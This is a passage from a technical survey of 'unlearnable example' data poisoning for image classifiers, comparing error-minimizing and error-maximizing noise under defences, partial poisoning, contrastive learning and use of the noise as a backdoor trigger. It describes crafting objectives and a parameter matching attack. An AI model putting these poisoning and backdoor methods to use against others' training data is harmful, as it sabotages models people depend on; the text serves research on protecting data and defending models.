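| UEraser-Max | 93.61 | 79.05 | Error-maximizing |
| Bit-depth reduction | 37.94 | 70.75 | Error-minimizing |
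| JPEG | 80.72 | 84.08 | Error-minimizing |
| AVATAR | 75.62 | 87.75 | Error-minimizing |

Training lasted 60 to 300 epochs depending on the defence, so comparing the two poisons under one defence is more reliable than comparing two defences.

The smoothing result in *APBench* provides almost no evidence about blurring. *APBench* used a 3-by-3 filter with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measured in pixels, that is so narrow that neighbouring pixels get practically no weight, and the image hardly changes. Fowl and colleagues' 11.94% is therefore the more useful figure for smoothing, though it covers only their own poison.

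Error-minimizing noise is the stronger poison under three defences that tend to remove fine detail. One of these, bit-depth reduction, keeps two bits for each colour value, which leaves four possible levels. A shift of 8 then changes the rounded value only if it moves the original across one of the three cut-offs between levels, which would happen to about one value in eleven if the values were evenly spread. Losing most of the individual changes probably breaks up a fine-grained pattern. A smooth patch can survive better because the few values that change all move in the same direction.

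AVATAR adds random noise to each image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise presumably obscures the fine-grained poison, and the diffusion model restores a plausible image without it. Broad colour shifts are harder to obscure with noise. The victim also needs a pretrained diffusion model, which makes AVATAR much more demanding than JPEG compression.

Victims who know they face error-minimizing noise can recover almost all the lost accuracy by converting images to greyscale, with little downside. Against error-maximizing noise, the best accuracy in the table is 87.75%, more than six points below clean training. For victims who don't know which poison they face, JPEG compression is the safest choice in the table because it keeps accuracy above 80% with either one. It also does about as well as adversarial training did in *APBench* and needs far less compute.

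### Larger images and stronger noise

The near-complete recovery from error-minimizing noise is partly a feature of CIFAR-10. *APBench* also tested this poison on CIFAR-100, on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Clean training (%) | No defence (%) | Greyscale (%) | JPEG (%) | UEraser-Max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.32 | 20.78 | 92.03 | 80.72 | 93.61 |
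| CIFAR-100 | 75.36 | 3.03 | 59.14 | 58.71 | 68.81 |
| SVHN | 96.03 | 10.33 | 65.66 | 86.14 | 90.24 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 72.44 | 2.94 | 12.20 | 31.73 | 44.07 |

On the ImageNet subset, greyscale conversion recovers less than ten points of accuracy, and even the best defence in the table leaves accuracy 28 points below clean training. The noise may depend less on colour there than on CIFAR-10. *APBench* does not include the error-maximizing poison in these tests, so how the two poisons rank under compression is known only for small images.

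A larger noise budget also makes compression less effective as a defense. When *APBench* doubled the error-minimizing noise on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, accuracy fell to 76.76% with greyscale conversion and 55.96% with JPEG. Noise this large is easier to see, so it is less attractive to someone who wants to post the photographs.

### Nonlinear transformations

Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets*, keep the poisoned images and add altered copies of them. The alterations include blurring, copying one colour channel into the other two, erosion (which shrinks the bright areas of an image) and dilation (which expands them).

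The victim chooses the alterations by trial and error. For each one, the victim alters a copy of every image in the poisoned training set, adds the copies to the set, retrains the model and measures its accuracy on clean images. The victim keeps the copies if accuracy has risen, before trying the next alteration. The process ends when accuracy reaches a target or the victim runs out of attempts. By then, the training set may be six times its original size.

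Hapuarachchi and colleagues tested this on 13 kinds of poison and compared it with orthogonal projection, a defence that removes linear patterns from the images. Their method gave higher accuracy on 11 of the 13, with relative gains from 0.65% to 234.74%. They list both error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise among the six poisons with very significant gains. Because the gains are relative to orthogonal projection, a large percentage may partly reflect how badly that defence did on that poison.

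The test also favors the victim in two ways. The clean test images are used to choose the alterations, which somewhat inflates the final accuracy. Hapuarachchi and colleagues also started from networks pretrained on ImageNet. In Hapuarachchi and Xiong's 2026 rerun, a pretrained network already did fairly well on error-maximizing data without augmentation. Some of the apparent recovery from error-maximizing noise may therefore come from the pretrained weights and the way such networks are usually trained, rather than from the transformations.

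### Augmentation that raises the loss

UEraser, which Qin, Gao and colleagues introduced in *Learning the Unlearnable* (2023), applies the idea of adversarial training to augmentation. In the stronger version, UEraser-Max, the victim makes K differently augmented copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T_k(x_i')),\,y_i\big)$$

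Here $T_k$ is a random combination of augmentations, such as irregular changes in brightness and contrast or swapping the colour channels. *APBench* used K = 5. Once a network has learned to rely on the noise, its loss on poisoned images is very low, whether the poisoner maximized or minimized the surrogate's loss. If an augmented copy has a high loss, the augmentation has therefore probably destroyed the noise. The augmentations can also change pixels by much more than the poisoner's budget of 8/255.

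In *APBench*, UEraser-Max gave the highest accuracy of any defence on error-minimizing data (93.61%) but reached only 79.05% on error-maximizing data. Swapping colour channels should especially disrupt noise that depends on colour, which may explain part of the gap. The same researchers created UEraser and *APBench*, so an outside test is useful.

In *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) argue that a poisoner can easily anticipate a short, fixed list of transformations and make noise that survives them. Liu and colleagues had already tried to craft error-minimizing noise that withstands greyscale conversion. Dang and colleagues' new method therefore searches a larger set of up to 18 operations, including rotations, colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion.

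Their method first trains a ResNet-18 on poisoned images until it relies on the noise, then freezes it. Next, it adjusts the augmentation settings θ by gradient steps to maximize

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(T_\theta(x')),\,y\big) - 0.1\,R_{\text{perc}} - 0.1\,R_{\text{pix}}$$

The first term rewards augmentations that make the frozen network fail. The other two penalize changes to the image's features in a separate pretrained network and to its pixel values, so that a dog still looks like a dog. The victim then trains a new network with the resulting augmentations, using the highest-loss copy of each image for the first 50 of 200 epochs, as in UEraser, and a single random copy after that. Without the highest-loss selection, training with the learned augmentations left clean test accuracy near 25%.

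Dang and colleagues compared their gradient search with random choices from the same operations and with UEraser's fixed set, using the same training schedule for all three. They ran the gradient search on error-minimizing data and applied the result to both poisons:

| Victim | Augmentation | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient search | 80.00 | 80.00 |
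| ResNet-18 | Random choice | 77.29 | 77.29 |
| ResNet-18 | UEraser | 83.88 | 88.39 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient search | 83.09 | 83.17 |
| ResNet-50 | Random choice | 83.21 | 83.54 |
| ResNet-50 | UEraser | 86.13 | 89.10 |
| MobileNetV2 | Gradient search | 76.91 | 87.99 |
| MobileNetV2 | Random choice | 76.78 | 76.78 |
| MobileNetV2 | UEraser | 81.31 | 87.50 |

Three of the six results for gradient search and random choice are identical for the two poisons. Two different poisoned datasets are very unlikely to give exactly the same accuracy that often, so a copying error or a dataset mix-up seems more likely. Dang and colleagues take the match on ResNet-18 as a sign that the two kinds of noise have a similar structure, but the figures are too doubtful to support that conclusion.

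On error-minimizing data, where the search and the test used the same kind of poison, gradient search beat random choice by 2.7 points on the ResNet-18 and made practically no difference on the other two architectures. UEraser's fixed augmentations did better than gradient search on all three. On the ResNet-18, UEraser's accuracy on this data ranged from 69.24% with a poor ordering of its augmentations to 83.88% with the best one.

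Dang and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise was the stronger poison against UEraser on all three architectures, the opposite of *APBench*'s ranking. They used UEraser's augmentations as implemented in *APBench* but trained for 200 epochs from a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 300 epochs and a default rate of 0.1 in *APBench*. The lower rate might account for the better recovery from error-maximizing noise, since Zhu and colleagues found that small learning rates help victims of poisoned data, but it doesn't explain why accuracy on error-minimizing data fell by almost ten points. The network may start to rely on that noise again once the victim stops choosing the highest-loss copy. Training with a longer first phase would test this.

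## Training sets that are only partly poisoned

In most of the experiments so far, the victims had only poisoned images to train on. A real scraper would usually have a mixture, because only some people protect their photographs. The harm then depends on which images are poisoned. If the poisoned images are a random share of every class, the clean remainder is enough to train a good model. If they include every image of one class, the model fails on that class, even if the class is a tiny part of the training set.

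### What a random share of poisoned images adds

Huang and colleagues added sample-wise error-minimizing noise to a random 80% of CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 86.85% accuracy, compared with 19.93% when every image was poisoned. Most of this recovery came from the 10,000 clean images, which gave 84.30% on their own. The 40,000 poisoned images added only 2.55 points, while 40,000 clean ones would have added more than ten.

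The useful measure at partial coverage is therefore the difference

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy(mixture)} - \text{accuracy(clean part alone)}$$

A gain of zero means that the poisoned images are worth nothing to the victim, as if the owner had never released them. If the gain is negative, the victim would do better to throw them away. Both founding papers report the two accuracies on CIFAR-10, with noise of 8/255:

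| Share poisoned | Error-minimizing: clean part alone (%) | Mixture (%) | Gain | Error-maximizing: clean part alone (%) | Mixture (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.75 | 94.38 | +0.63 | 93.90 | 93.65 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 92.56 | 93.10 | +0.54 | – | – | – |
| 50% | – | – | – | 92.48 | 92.20 | −0.28 |
| 60% | 89.77 | 91.90 | +2.13 | – | – | – |
| 80% | 84.30 | 86.85 | +2.55 | 87.90 | 88.23 | +0.33 |
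| 90% | – | – | – | 82.30 | 85.34 | +3.04 |

Class-wise error-minimizing noise gives similar gains, up to 2.93 points at 80% coverage.

Fowl and colleagues say that a victim would have done just as well by identifying and discarding the poisoned images, whereas they describe error-minimizing data as slightly helpful. The first claim holds when up to 80% of the training set is poisoned, where keeping the poisoned images raises accuracy by a third of a point or less. It fails at 90%, where keeping them adds 3.04 points and the reported uncertainty of each accuracy is less than a tenth of a point. The ImageNet results follow the same pattern, with a gain of 2.63 points at 90%, a gain of 0.76 at 80% and a loss of 1.59 at 50%.

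At 80% coverage, the only high level that both papers tested, error-maximizing data looks less useful than error-minimizing data, but the papers' clean baselines differ. The same number of clean images gave 84.30% accuracy in one paper and 87.90% in the other, a 3.6-point gap that is larger than any gain in the table. A victim that already gets higher accuracy from the clean images has less to gain from adding others.

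Dividing each gain by the gain from the same images without noise partly corrects for this. At 80% coverage, error-minimizing images keep about 24% of their value to the victim and error-maximizing images keep about 5%. At 90%, error-maximizing images keep about 25%. The difference at 80% therefore remains after the correction, but the error-maximizing poison loses its advantage at 90%.

Some of the gain may come from longer training rather than from the poisoned images themselves. If the victim trains for the same number of epochs in both cases, a model trained on a mixture with 80% poisoned images gets five times as many weight updates as one trained on the clean part alone.

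Two papers from 2026 extend the error-minimizing results. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports results for class-wise noise at every level of coverage from 10% to 90%. Its figures at 20, 40, 60 and 80% are identical to those of Huang and colleagues, so they don't count as a second measurement, but its figures at the other levels are new. At 90% coverage the gain was 2.57 points, close to the 3.04 that Fowl and colleagues found for their poison.

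When the same paper repeats the test with a filter that removes fine detail from the images, the gain at 90% coverage rises to 7.79 points. The filter probably makes the poisoned images more useful, but the size of the effect is doubtful. In the same table, adding 5,000 poisoned images to 45,000 clean ones produced a gain of more than five points, which suggests that the clean baseline is too low.

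*When Priors Backfire* (2026) uses a victim pretrained on ImageNet, and error-minimizing images are much more useful to it. They added 6.64 points of accuracy at 80% coverage and 9.71 at 90%, about 65% and 59% of what clean images would have added. This victim also does fairly well without any clean images, reaching 61.82% accuracy, so the noise was already weaker against it.

### Both poisons in the same mixture

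Neither 2026 paper includes an error-maximizing poison in its coverage test. Wang and colleagues do compare both directions, using the versions of the two recipes that they crafted with strong augmentation. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at four levels of coverage:

| Share poisoned | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing, class-targeted (%) | Error-maximizing, untargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
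| 100% | 18.9 | 9.2 | 29.7 |
| 95% | 75.6 | 82.1 | 84.2 |
| 90% | 82.2 | 86.6 | 89.2 |
| 80% | 87.6 | 89.8 | 91.2 |

The class-targeted poison does the most damage when every training image is poisoned. Replacing 5% of the poisoned images (2,500) with clean ones raises the trained model's accuracy by 73 points, and the error-minimizing poison then becomes the most damaging of the three.

Wang and colleagues don't report accuracy for the clean part alone, so the gains from adding poisoned images are unknown. The poisons can still be compared with each other, because the amount of clean data is the same within each row. At 95% coverage, the victim's accuracy is 6.5 points lower with error-minimizing images than with class-targeted ones, and 8.6 points lower than with untargeted ones. The gaps shrink as the clean share grows, to 2.2 and 3.6 points at 80% coverage.

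The reversal is even clearer for victims who first learn image features without labels, using a method such as SimCLR. When the whole training set is poisoned, the error-minimizing poison is the weakest of the three against SimCLR, leaving it with 52.4% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for the class-targeted poison and 32.3% for the untargeted one. When 95% of the set is poisoned, the error-minimizing poison is the strongest, with 69.7% accuracy compared with 76.8% and 74.2%.

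A possible reason is that error-maximizing noise lets a network learn a good deal about real images before starting to rely on the noise, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed with peak accuracies. A few clean images might stop the network from losing what it has learned. Error-minimizing noise interferes from the first epoch, so there is less learning to preserve. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the augmented poisons may behave differently from the originals.

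*Beyond Full Poisoning* puts the two original methods side by side and finds the opposite ranking. The budget was 25/255, about three times the usual one, and these are the accuracies with 80% of the images poisoned:

| Dataset | All images clean (%) | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing, class-targeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.1 | 90.9 | 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 71.8 | 69.7 |
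| ImageNet, 100 classes | 62.1 | 59.3 | 57.5 |

The error-maximizing poison is stronger on all four datasets, though by less than four points. At 60% coverage, the order varies by dataset. With the error-minimizing poison on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 90.1% at 60% coverage to 90.9% at 80%, even though the victim has fewer clean images. Differences of a point or two in this table are therefore not very meaningful.

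The matched tests thus disagree about which poison is less useful to the victim in a mixture. The larger budget or the strong augmentation could be responsible, and varying them one at a time would settle it. The overall accuracy matters more to a data owner than this disagreement. Even with noise of 25/255 on 80% of CIFAR-10, neither poison brought accuracy below 87%, and withholding those images would have lowered it about as much.

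### The noise as a trigger

Huang and colleagues tested whether a network ignores the noise when only part of its training set is poisoned, using class-wise noise as the trigger of a backdoor attack. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with noise added to different shares of the training data, then took clean test images and added the noise pattern of a randomly chosen wrong class. The trigger worked if the network predicted that class.

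Error-maximizing noise worked more than 75% of the time when only 20% of the training images carried it. Error-minimizing noise and random noise each had to be in at least 80% of the images to reach a similar rate.

Huang and colleagues suggest that images with a high loss influence training more, so the network learns their noise better. Clean images probably strengthen this effect. They teach the network what a dog looks like, so it can easily classify a dog image with error-minimizing noise from its content alone, and learning the noise does little to lower the loss. Error-maximizing noise misleads a network that has learned from clean images, and the loss stays high until the network learns that the noise pattern also means "dog".

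This would explain why error-maximizing images added so little in Fowl and colleagues' test. If the network classifies them by their noise, it may learn less from their content. But this doesn't fit Wang and colleagues' results, where error-maximizing images were the more useful kind. The trigger test used class-wise noise, while the coverage tests of error-maximizing poisons used sample-wise noise, so their results may not be comparable.

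The test shows that a network can learn the noise and still work on ordinary images. Ordinary test images have no noise, and the network can classify them by their real content, which it learned from the unpoisoned training images. If an owner adds class-wise error-maximizing noise to a fifth of a dataset, a model trained on it will probably classify clean photographs well but contain a backdoor that anyone with the noise patterns could use.

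### A poison designed for mixed data

*Beyond Full Poisoning* also proposes an attack for poisoners who control only part of the training set. The usual objective is a high loss on clean images, but in this case the victim also trains on clean images from the same distribution, which lowers that loss. The paper suggests that this conflict is why simple extensions of existing attacks fail.

The new method, called the parameter matching attack, avoids the conflict by aiming for a particular set of bad weights. The poisoner first needs some extra clean images to stand in for the victim's, and can set aside part of their own collection for this. Two networks then train in parallel:

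1. The destination model trains on the extra clean images and on the owner's images with random wrong labels, which makes it perform badly.
2. The surrogate trains on the same clean images and on the owner's images with noise and correct labels.
3. After each update, the poisoner adjusts the noise by gradient steps so that the surrogate's weights move closer to the destination model's.

The distance that the poisoner minimizes is

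$$d = \frac{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1}\|^2}{\|\theta^{\text{des}}_{t+1}-\theta^{\text{des}}_{t}\|^2}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the surrogate's weights and $\theta^{\text{des}}$ for the destination model's. The denominator is the size of the destination model's latest update. Updates shrink as training goes on, and dividing by them keeps the signal from fading.

The attack belongs to neither family because the poisoner never directly raises or lowers the loss on the poisoned images. But its aim is close to the one Fowl and colleagues describe for their own poison, since they compare training on error-maximizing images to training on images with wrong labels.

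On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached these accuracies, compared with 94.2% when all the images were clean:

| Budget | 20% poisoned (%) | 40% poisoned (%) | 60% poisoned (%) | 80% poisoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16/255 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25/255 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

The paper compares the victim's accuracy with that of a model trained on a fully clean set, and doesn't report accuracy from training on the clean part alone. At 80% coverage the victim had at most 10,000 clean images, and training on that many gave 84% to 88% accuracy in the founding papers. By that rough standard, the poisoned images still help the victim at the usual budget of 8/255, but at 25/255 they lower its accuracy by more than 20 points. Neither original poison does nearly this much harm at partial coverage.

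Common defences recover little of the lost accuracy. With 80% of the images poisoned at 25/255, Cutout, CutMix, Mixup and adversarial training left accuracy between 58.7% and 67.1%. But a victim who knows which source each image came from can train a separate model on each source and test it on clean images. A model trained on a poisoned source performs very badly, and this check found the poisoned source every time. The victim can then drop that source, which leaves the owner with no gain.

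The other drawbacks are the size of the noise, which can change a colour value by almost a tenth of the scale, and the share of the training set that must be poisoned. The paper argues that requiring 40% is reasonable, because to stay below that a victim would need more than one and a half times as much clean data as the owner released. This is a fair point about someone who publishes a large dataset, but it doesn't help a person whose photographs are a tiny part of a scraped collection.

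### When every image of a class is poisoned

A person who can poison only their own images can still succeed if the model treats that person as a separate class. Huang and colleagues tested the simplest case by adding error-minimizing noise to all the bird images in CIFAR-10 and leaving the other nine classes clean. A ResNet-18 trained on this set misclassified most clean test images of birds, and with class-wise noise it misclassified almost all of them. Its accuracy on the other classes hardly changed.

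In the 2026 coverage test, a victim trained with class-wise error-minimizing noise on a random 10% of the images reached 95.29% accuracy, with no visible damage. Poisoning all the birds, which make up 10% of the training set, takes the same amount of noise, but poisoning at random leaves the victim some clean birds to learn from.

The network assigns birds to other classes but doesn't mistake other animals for birds. This makes sense if it has learned to recognize birds by the noise in their training images. Clean test images lack that noise, so the network almost never predicts "bird" and gives each bird the label of the other class it most resembles.

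Poisoning several classes at once works the same way. Huang and colleagues used noise generated on ImageNet to protect the airplanes, cars, ships and trucks in CIFAR-10. The network failed on those four classes, while the six animal classes were unaffected. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* repeats the bird test with its own class-wise noise and gets nearly 0% accuracy on birds, which it describes as similar to the result with error-minimizing noise.

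All of these tests use error-minimizing noise. The face recognition experiments, where each person is a class, come closest to comparing the two families on whole classes. The 50 protected people were less than half a percent of the 10,575 in WebFace, yet the model recognized them only 16% of the time with error-minimizing noise and 8% with the error-maximizing poison.

The factor of two is weak evidence about the loss direction because the surrogates were so unequal. The two results do show that either poison can protect a very small group, provided the victim has no clean photographs of the group's members. Old photographs, or ones that friends have posted, would break that condition.

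The protection also depends on how the face recognition system works. The model in these tests chooses a name from a fixed list. Many systems instead perform verification, comparing the features of two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. When Huang and colleagues used their partly poisoned model for verification, it still worked well on the protected people, though somewhat less well than on the others. The model had learned to extract useful features from any face by training on the 10,525 clean identities, and earlier research had trained a good feature extractor on only 2,622 identities.

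Preventing face verification required adding noise to all of WebFace. The standard measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.9975 with clean training data to 0.5321. Fowl and colleagues report only how often their model identified the right person, so it is unclear whether an error-maximizing poison would work better against verification.

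## Victims that use contrastive learning or pretrained weights

Most of the victims discussed so far trained a network from random weights to predict the labels. Many real victims would instead learn general image features without labels, or download a network already trained on clean images. Either choice makes ordinary error-minimizing noise much less effective. Error-maximizing noise loses far less of its effectiveness when the victim learns without labels, but there is little evidence about how it affects pretrained networks.

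Contrastive learning is the main way to learn features without labels. The victim makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of each image by cropping, flipping, changing the colours and sometimes converting to greyscale. The network turns each view into a list of numbers, its features. Training makes the features of an image's two views more similar and, in most versions, makes the features of different images less similar. The victim then freezes the network and trains a linear classifier on its features, using labels for the first time. SimCLR is a standard contrastive algorithm, and MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam are variants.

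### Accuracy after contrastive learning

Wang and colleagues ran SimCLR on the original versions of both poisons before testing augmented versions at partial coverage. They used a ResNet-18 and poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with noise of 8/255. SimCLR reached 91.3% accuracy when trained on clean data and 89.0% on error-minimizing data, but only 48.4% on class-targeted error-maximizing data and 41.5% on untargeted error-maximizing data.

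The other algorithms, MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam, gave similar results, with 51% to 54% accuracy on class-targeted data and 31% to 44% on untargeted data. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, all four algorithms reached about 89% on error-minimizing data.

Strong augmentations are a more likely reason than missing labels for the failure of error-minimizing noise against contrastive learning. Missing labels may be part of the explanation, since He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, point out that noise made for ordinary training forms clusters by class, which should be of little use against a method that ignores classes. But error-minimizing noise also fails against supervised contrastive learning, which uses labels from the start to pull together images of the same class. In *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*,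 a victim trained this way reached 89.04% accuracy on error-minimizing data, compared with 18.47% for ordinary training. Supervised contrastive learning normally uses the same strong augmentations as SimCLR.

### The alignment and uniformity gaps

Wang and colleagues describe the damage with two standard measures of contrastive features. Let g be the trained network, with its features scaled to length one, and let π and τ be random augmentations. For a dataset D,

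$$\mathcal{A}(D)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\pi,\tau}\,\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(x))\|^2$$

$$\mathcal{U}(D)=\log \mathbb{E}_{x,z,\pi,\tau}\,e^{-2\|g(\pi(x))-g(\tau(z))\|^2}$$

The alignment loss $\mathcal{A}$ is low when two views of the same image have similar features. The uniformity loss $\mathcal{U}$ is low when the features of different images, x and z, are spread widely. Each gap is the loss on clean images minus the loss on poisoned ones, so a large gap means the network performs much better on poisoned images than on clean ones.

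| Poison | Alignment gap | Uniformity gap | SimCLR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | 0.05 | 0.03 | 89.0 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 0.18 | 0.44 | 48.4 |
| Error-maximizing, untargeted | 0.17 | 0.77 | 41.5 |

When clean and poisoned images have similar features, a linear classifier trained on poisoned images also works on clean ones. If the features differ greatly, the classifier can fail on clean images even though it classifies the poisoned ones almost perfectly.

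Across 16 poisons, SimCLR's accuracy had a correlation of −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap. The gaps separate poisons that work against SimCLR from those that don't. Ten poisons left accuracy above 86% and had gaps of at most 0.13, while the other six left it below 49% and had much larger gaps. Two groups that far apart produce a strong correlation even if the gaps barely track differences in accuracy within each group. Among the six effective poisons alone, the published figures give correlations of −0.61 for alignment and −0.17 for uniformity, but six poisons are too few to make either figure reliable.

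The correlations also don't show that the gaps cause the low accuracy, since both are measured on the same poisoned network. A better test is to change one setting of a single poison. When Wang and colleagues raised the augmentation strength in an error-minimizing recipe from 0 to 0.6, the alignment gap rose from 0.14 to 0.27, the uniformity gap rose from 0.07 to 0.34, and SimCLR's accuracy fell steadily from 83.5% to 52.4%. This makes the link more convincing, although stronger augmentation could also lower accuracy in other ways.

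### A linear classifier trained on clean images

SimCLR's low accuracy on error-maximizing data depends on training the linear classifier on poisoned images too. He and colleagues trained it on clean ones instead, and most of the damage disappeared:

| Contrastive algorithm | Error-minimizing (%) | Error-maximizing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.3 | 81.5 |
| MoCo | 90.9 | 80.3 |
| BYOL | 91.6 | 78.6 |

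SimCLR reached 91.8% on clean data in their setup, so the error-maximizing poison lowered its accuracy by about ten points. Wang and colleagues confirmed that training the linear classifier on clean images weakens this poison. The network evidently still learns useful features from error-maximizing data, but a classifier trained on poisoned images puts the wrong weights on those features.

Which test is more realistic depends on the victim. Wang et al. argue that a scraper has no access to the unprotected images. He et al. consider a company that learns features from scraped images and applies them to a separate, clean dataset. Neither original poison offers much protection against such a company.

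### Crafting through contrastive-style augmentation

Wang and colleagues repaired both recipes by using SimCLR's augmentations during crafting. The surrogate still trains with labels, but on strongly augmented images, and the poisoner computes each PGD step through the same augmentations. For error-minimizing noise, both the surrogate and the noise now lower

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(\pi(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

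with a new random augmentation π at each step.

The idea is that training with labels on such images partly imitates contrastive training. When a ResNet-18 was trained this way, the contrastive loss fell along with the classification loss, even though training minimized only the classification loss. The paper also proves, for a simplified network and loss, that a low classification loss puts an upper limit on the contrastive loss. It acknowledges that this limit is loose, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

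The table shows the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training data | Ordinary training (%) | SimCLR (%) | MoCo (%) | BYOL (%) | SimSiam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.5 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.3 | 90.7 |
| Class-targeted, original | 9.5 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 |
| Untargeted, original | 9.6 | 41.5 | 31.5 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Error-minimizing, augmented | 18.9 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 58.2 | 34.5 |
| Class-targeted, augmented | 9.2 | 39.1 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
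| Untargeted, augmented | 29.7 | 32.3 | 23.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 |

Augmented error-minimizing noise lowers SimCLR's accuracy by 38.9 points, compared with 2.3 for the original noise. Augmenting the class-targeted poison increases the drop from 42.9 points to 52.2. Ordinary training does about as badly on these two poisons as it did before augmentation, but augmentation makes the untargeted poison noticeably weaker against ordinary training.

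Greyscale conversion accounts for most of the improvement in error-minimizing noise. SimCLR reached 83.5% accuracy with the strength of every added augmentation set to zero. Greyscale alone lowered this to 58.7%, while stronger cropping alone raised it to 88.7%. For the class-targeted poison, greyscale alone made almost no difference, and cropping helped most.

This is consistent with greyscale conversion weakening ordinary error-minimizing noise. SimCLR converts some of its views to greyscale, so the network can't rely on that noise to match them. The augmented version still works after greyscale conversion because it is crafted through that conversion. An ordinarily trained victim that converted every image to greyscale reached only 18.2% accuracy against this version.

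### Objective or recipe

The repair's success suggests that most of the original gap comes from the recipe, not the direction of the loss. Before the repair, SimCLR's accuracy was 40.6 points higher on error-minimizing data than on class-targeted data. With both poisons augmented, the difference is 13.3 points. The repaired recipe also trains its surrogate for much longer than Huang and colleagues did, which may explain why accuracy had already fallen to 83.5% without stronger augmentation.

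Another loss-lowering method supports this conclusion. Contrastive poisoning, which He and colleagues introduced, keeps the min-min structure but replaces the classification loss with the contrastive loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta_i\}\big)$$

The sample-wise version reduced SimCLR's accuracy to 44.9%, even with a linear classifier trained on clean images. The noise makes the two views of a poisoned image easy to match, so the network learns much less about the image. Error-minimizing noise can therefore poison contrastive learning very effectively if it minimizes the loss that the victim uses. However, the noise doesn't have to carry any information about the class. An ordinary classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on sample-wise noise made with SimCLR reached 94.5% accuracy.

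The loss direction may still matter. Hypocritical perturbations lower the loss and survive greyscale conversion, yet SimCLR reached 86.9% accuracy on them. They should have done more damage if only the surrogate's training and the noise's resistance to greyscale mattered. But the version Wang and colleagues tested comes from a lightly adversarially trained surrogate, so this isn't a clean test of the loss direction.

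Which augmented poison is stronger also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, SimCLR reached 13.6% accuracy when trained on error-minimizing data and 20.1% when trained on class-targeted data, the reverse of the order on CIFAR-10. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the accuracies were 5.2% and 20.3%.

But the CIFAR-100 reversal didn't replicate in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*. SimCLR reached 61.11% accuracy on augmented error-minimizing data, close to the 63.52% on clean data. It reached 18.31% on the augmented class-targeted poison, close to the original result. Augmentation may make the error-minimizing poison effective only under settings that the rerun didn't reproduce.

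The original class-targeted poison gave conflicting results on CIFAR-10. SimCLR trained on it reached 75.33% accuracy in the rerun but 48.4% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The rerun's poison still reduced the accuracy of ordinary training to 6.94%, so it wasn't generally weak. On CIFAR-100, the two papers' results agree to within a point. No published experiment explains the difference on CIFAR-10. In both papers, error-maximizing noise does more damage than ordinary error-minimizing noise, but the gap on SimCLR could be anywhere from about 13 to 41 points.

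### One poison for both kinds of training

*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* proposes a method for poisoners who don't know whether the victim will use labels. It alternates between two error-minimizing problems in each round:

1. The surrogate trains on a contrastive loss made from alignment and uniformity, and the poisoner adjusts the noise to lower that loss.
2. The same network trains with labels, and the poisoner adjusts the noise to lower the classification loss.

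The paper also tests a version in which the label-based noise raises the error instead. That version needs two separate networks, because error-maximizing noise requires a surrogate that has finished training. A third version keeps both error-minimizing problems but also uses separate networks, which makes it a fairer comparison. These are the victims' accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Victim's training | Error-minimizing, shared network (%) | Error-minimizing, separate networks (%) | Error-maximizing, separate networks (%) |
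|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.34 | 17.73 | 5.97 |
| Supervised contrastive | 41.72 | 84.11 | 32.00 |
| SimCLR | 35.43 | 50.48 | 56.52 |
| BYOL | 38.61 | 58.16 | 55.87 |
| MoCo | 30.98 | 47.36 | 41.17 |
| SimSiam | 15.58 | 51.19 | 48.28 |

The shared-network version has the best worst case for the attacker, since no victim exceeds 41.72% accuracy. The paper's explanation is that error-maximizing noise conflicts with contrastive poisoning, which lowers a loss, while two kinds of error-minimizing noise are compatible. But when both versions use separate networks, error-maximizing noise does more damage to five of the six victims. Sharing the network therefore seems to matter more than whether the noise raises or lowers the loss. However, the shared version is the least effective of the three against ordinary training.

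### Error-minimizing noise and pretrained victims

A victim with a pretrained network already has useful features before seeing any poisoned images. *When Priors Backfire* tests such victims by taking networks pretrained on ImageNet and training all their layers on poisoned data at a learning rate of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, error-minimizing noise had these effects:

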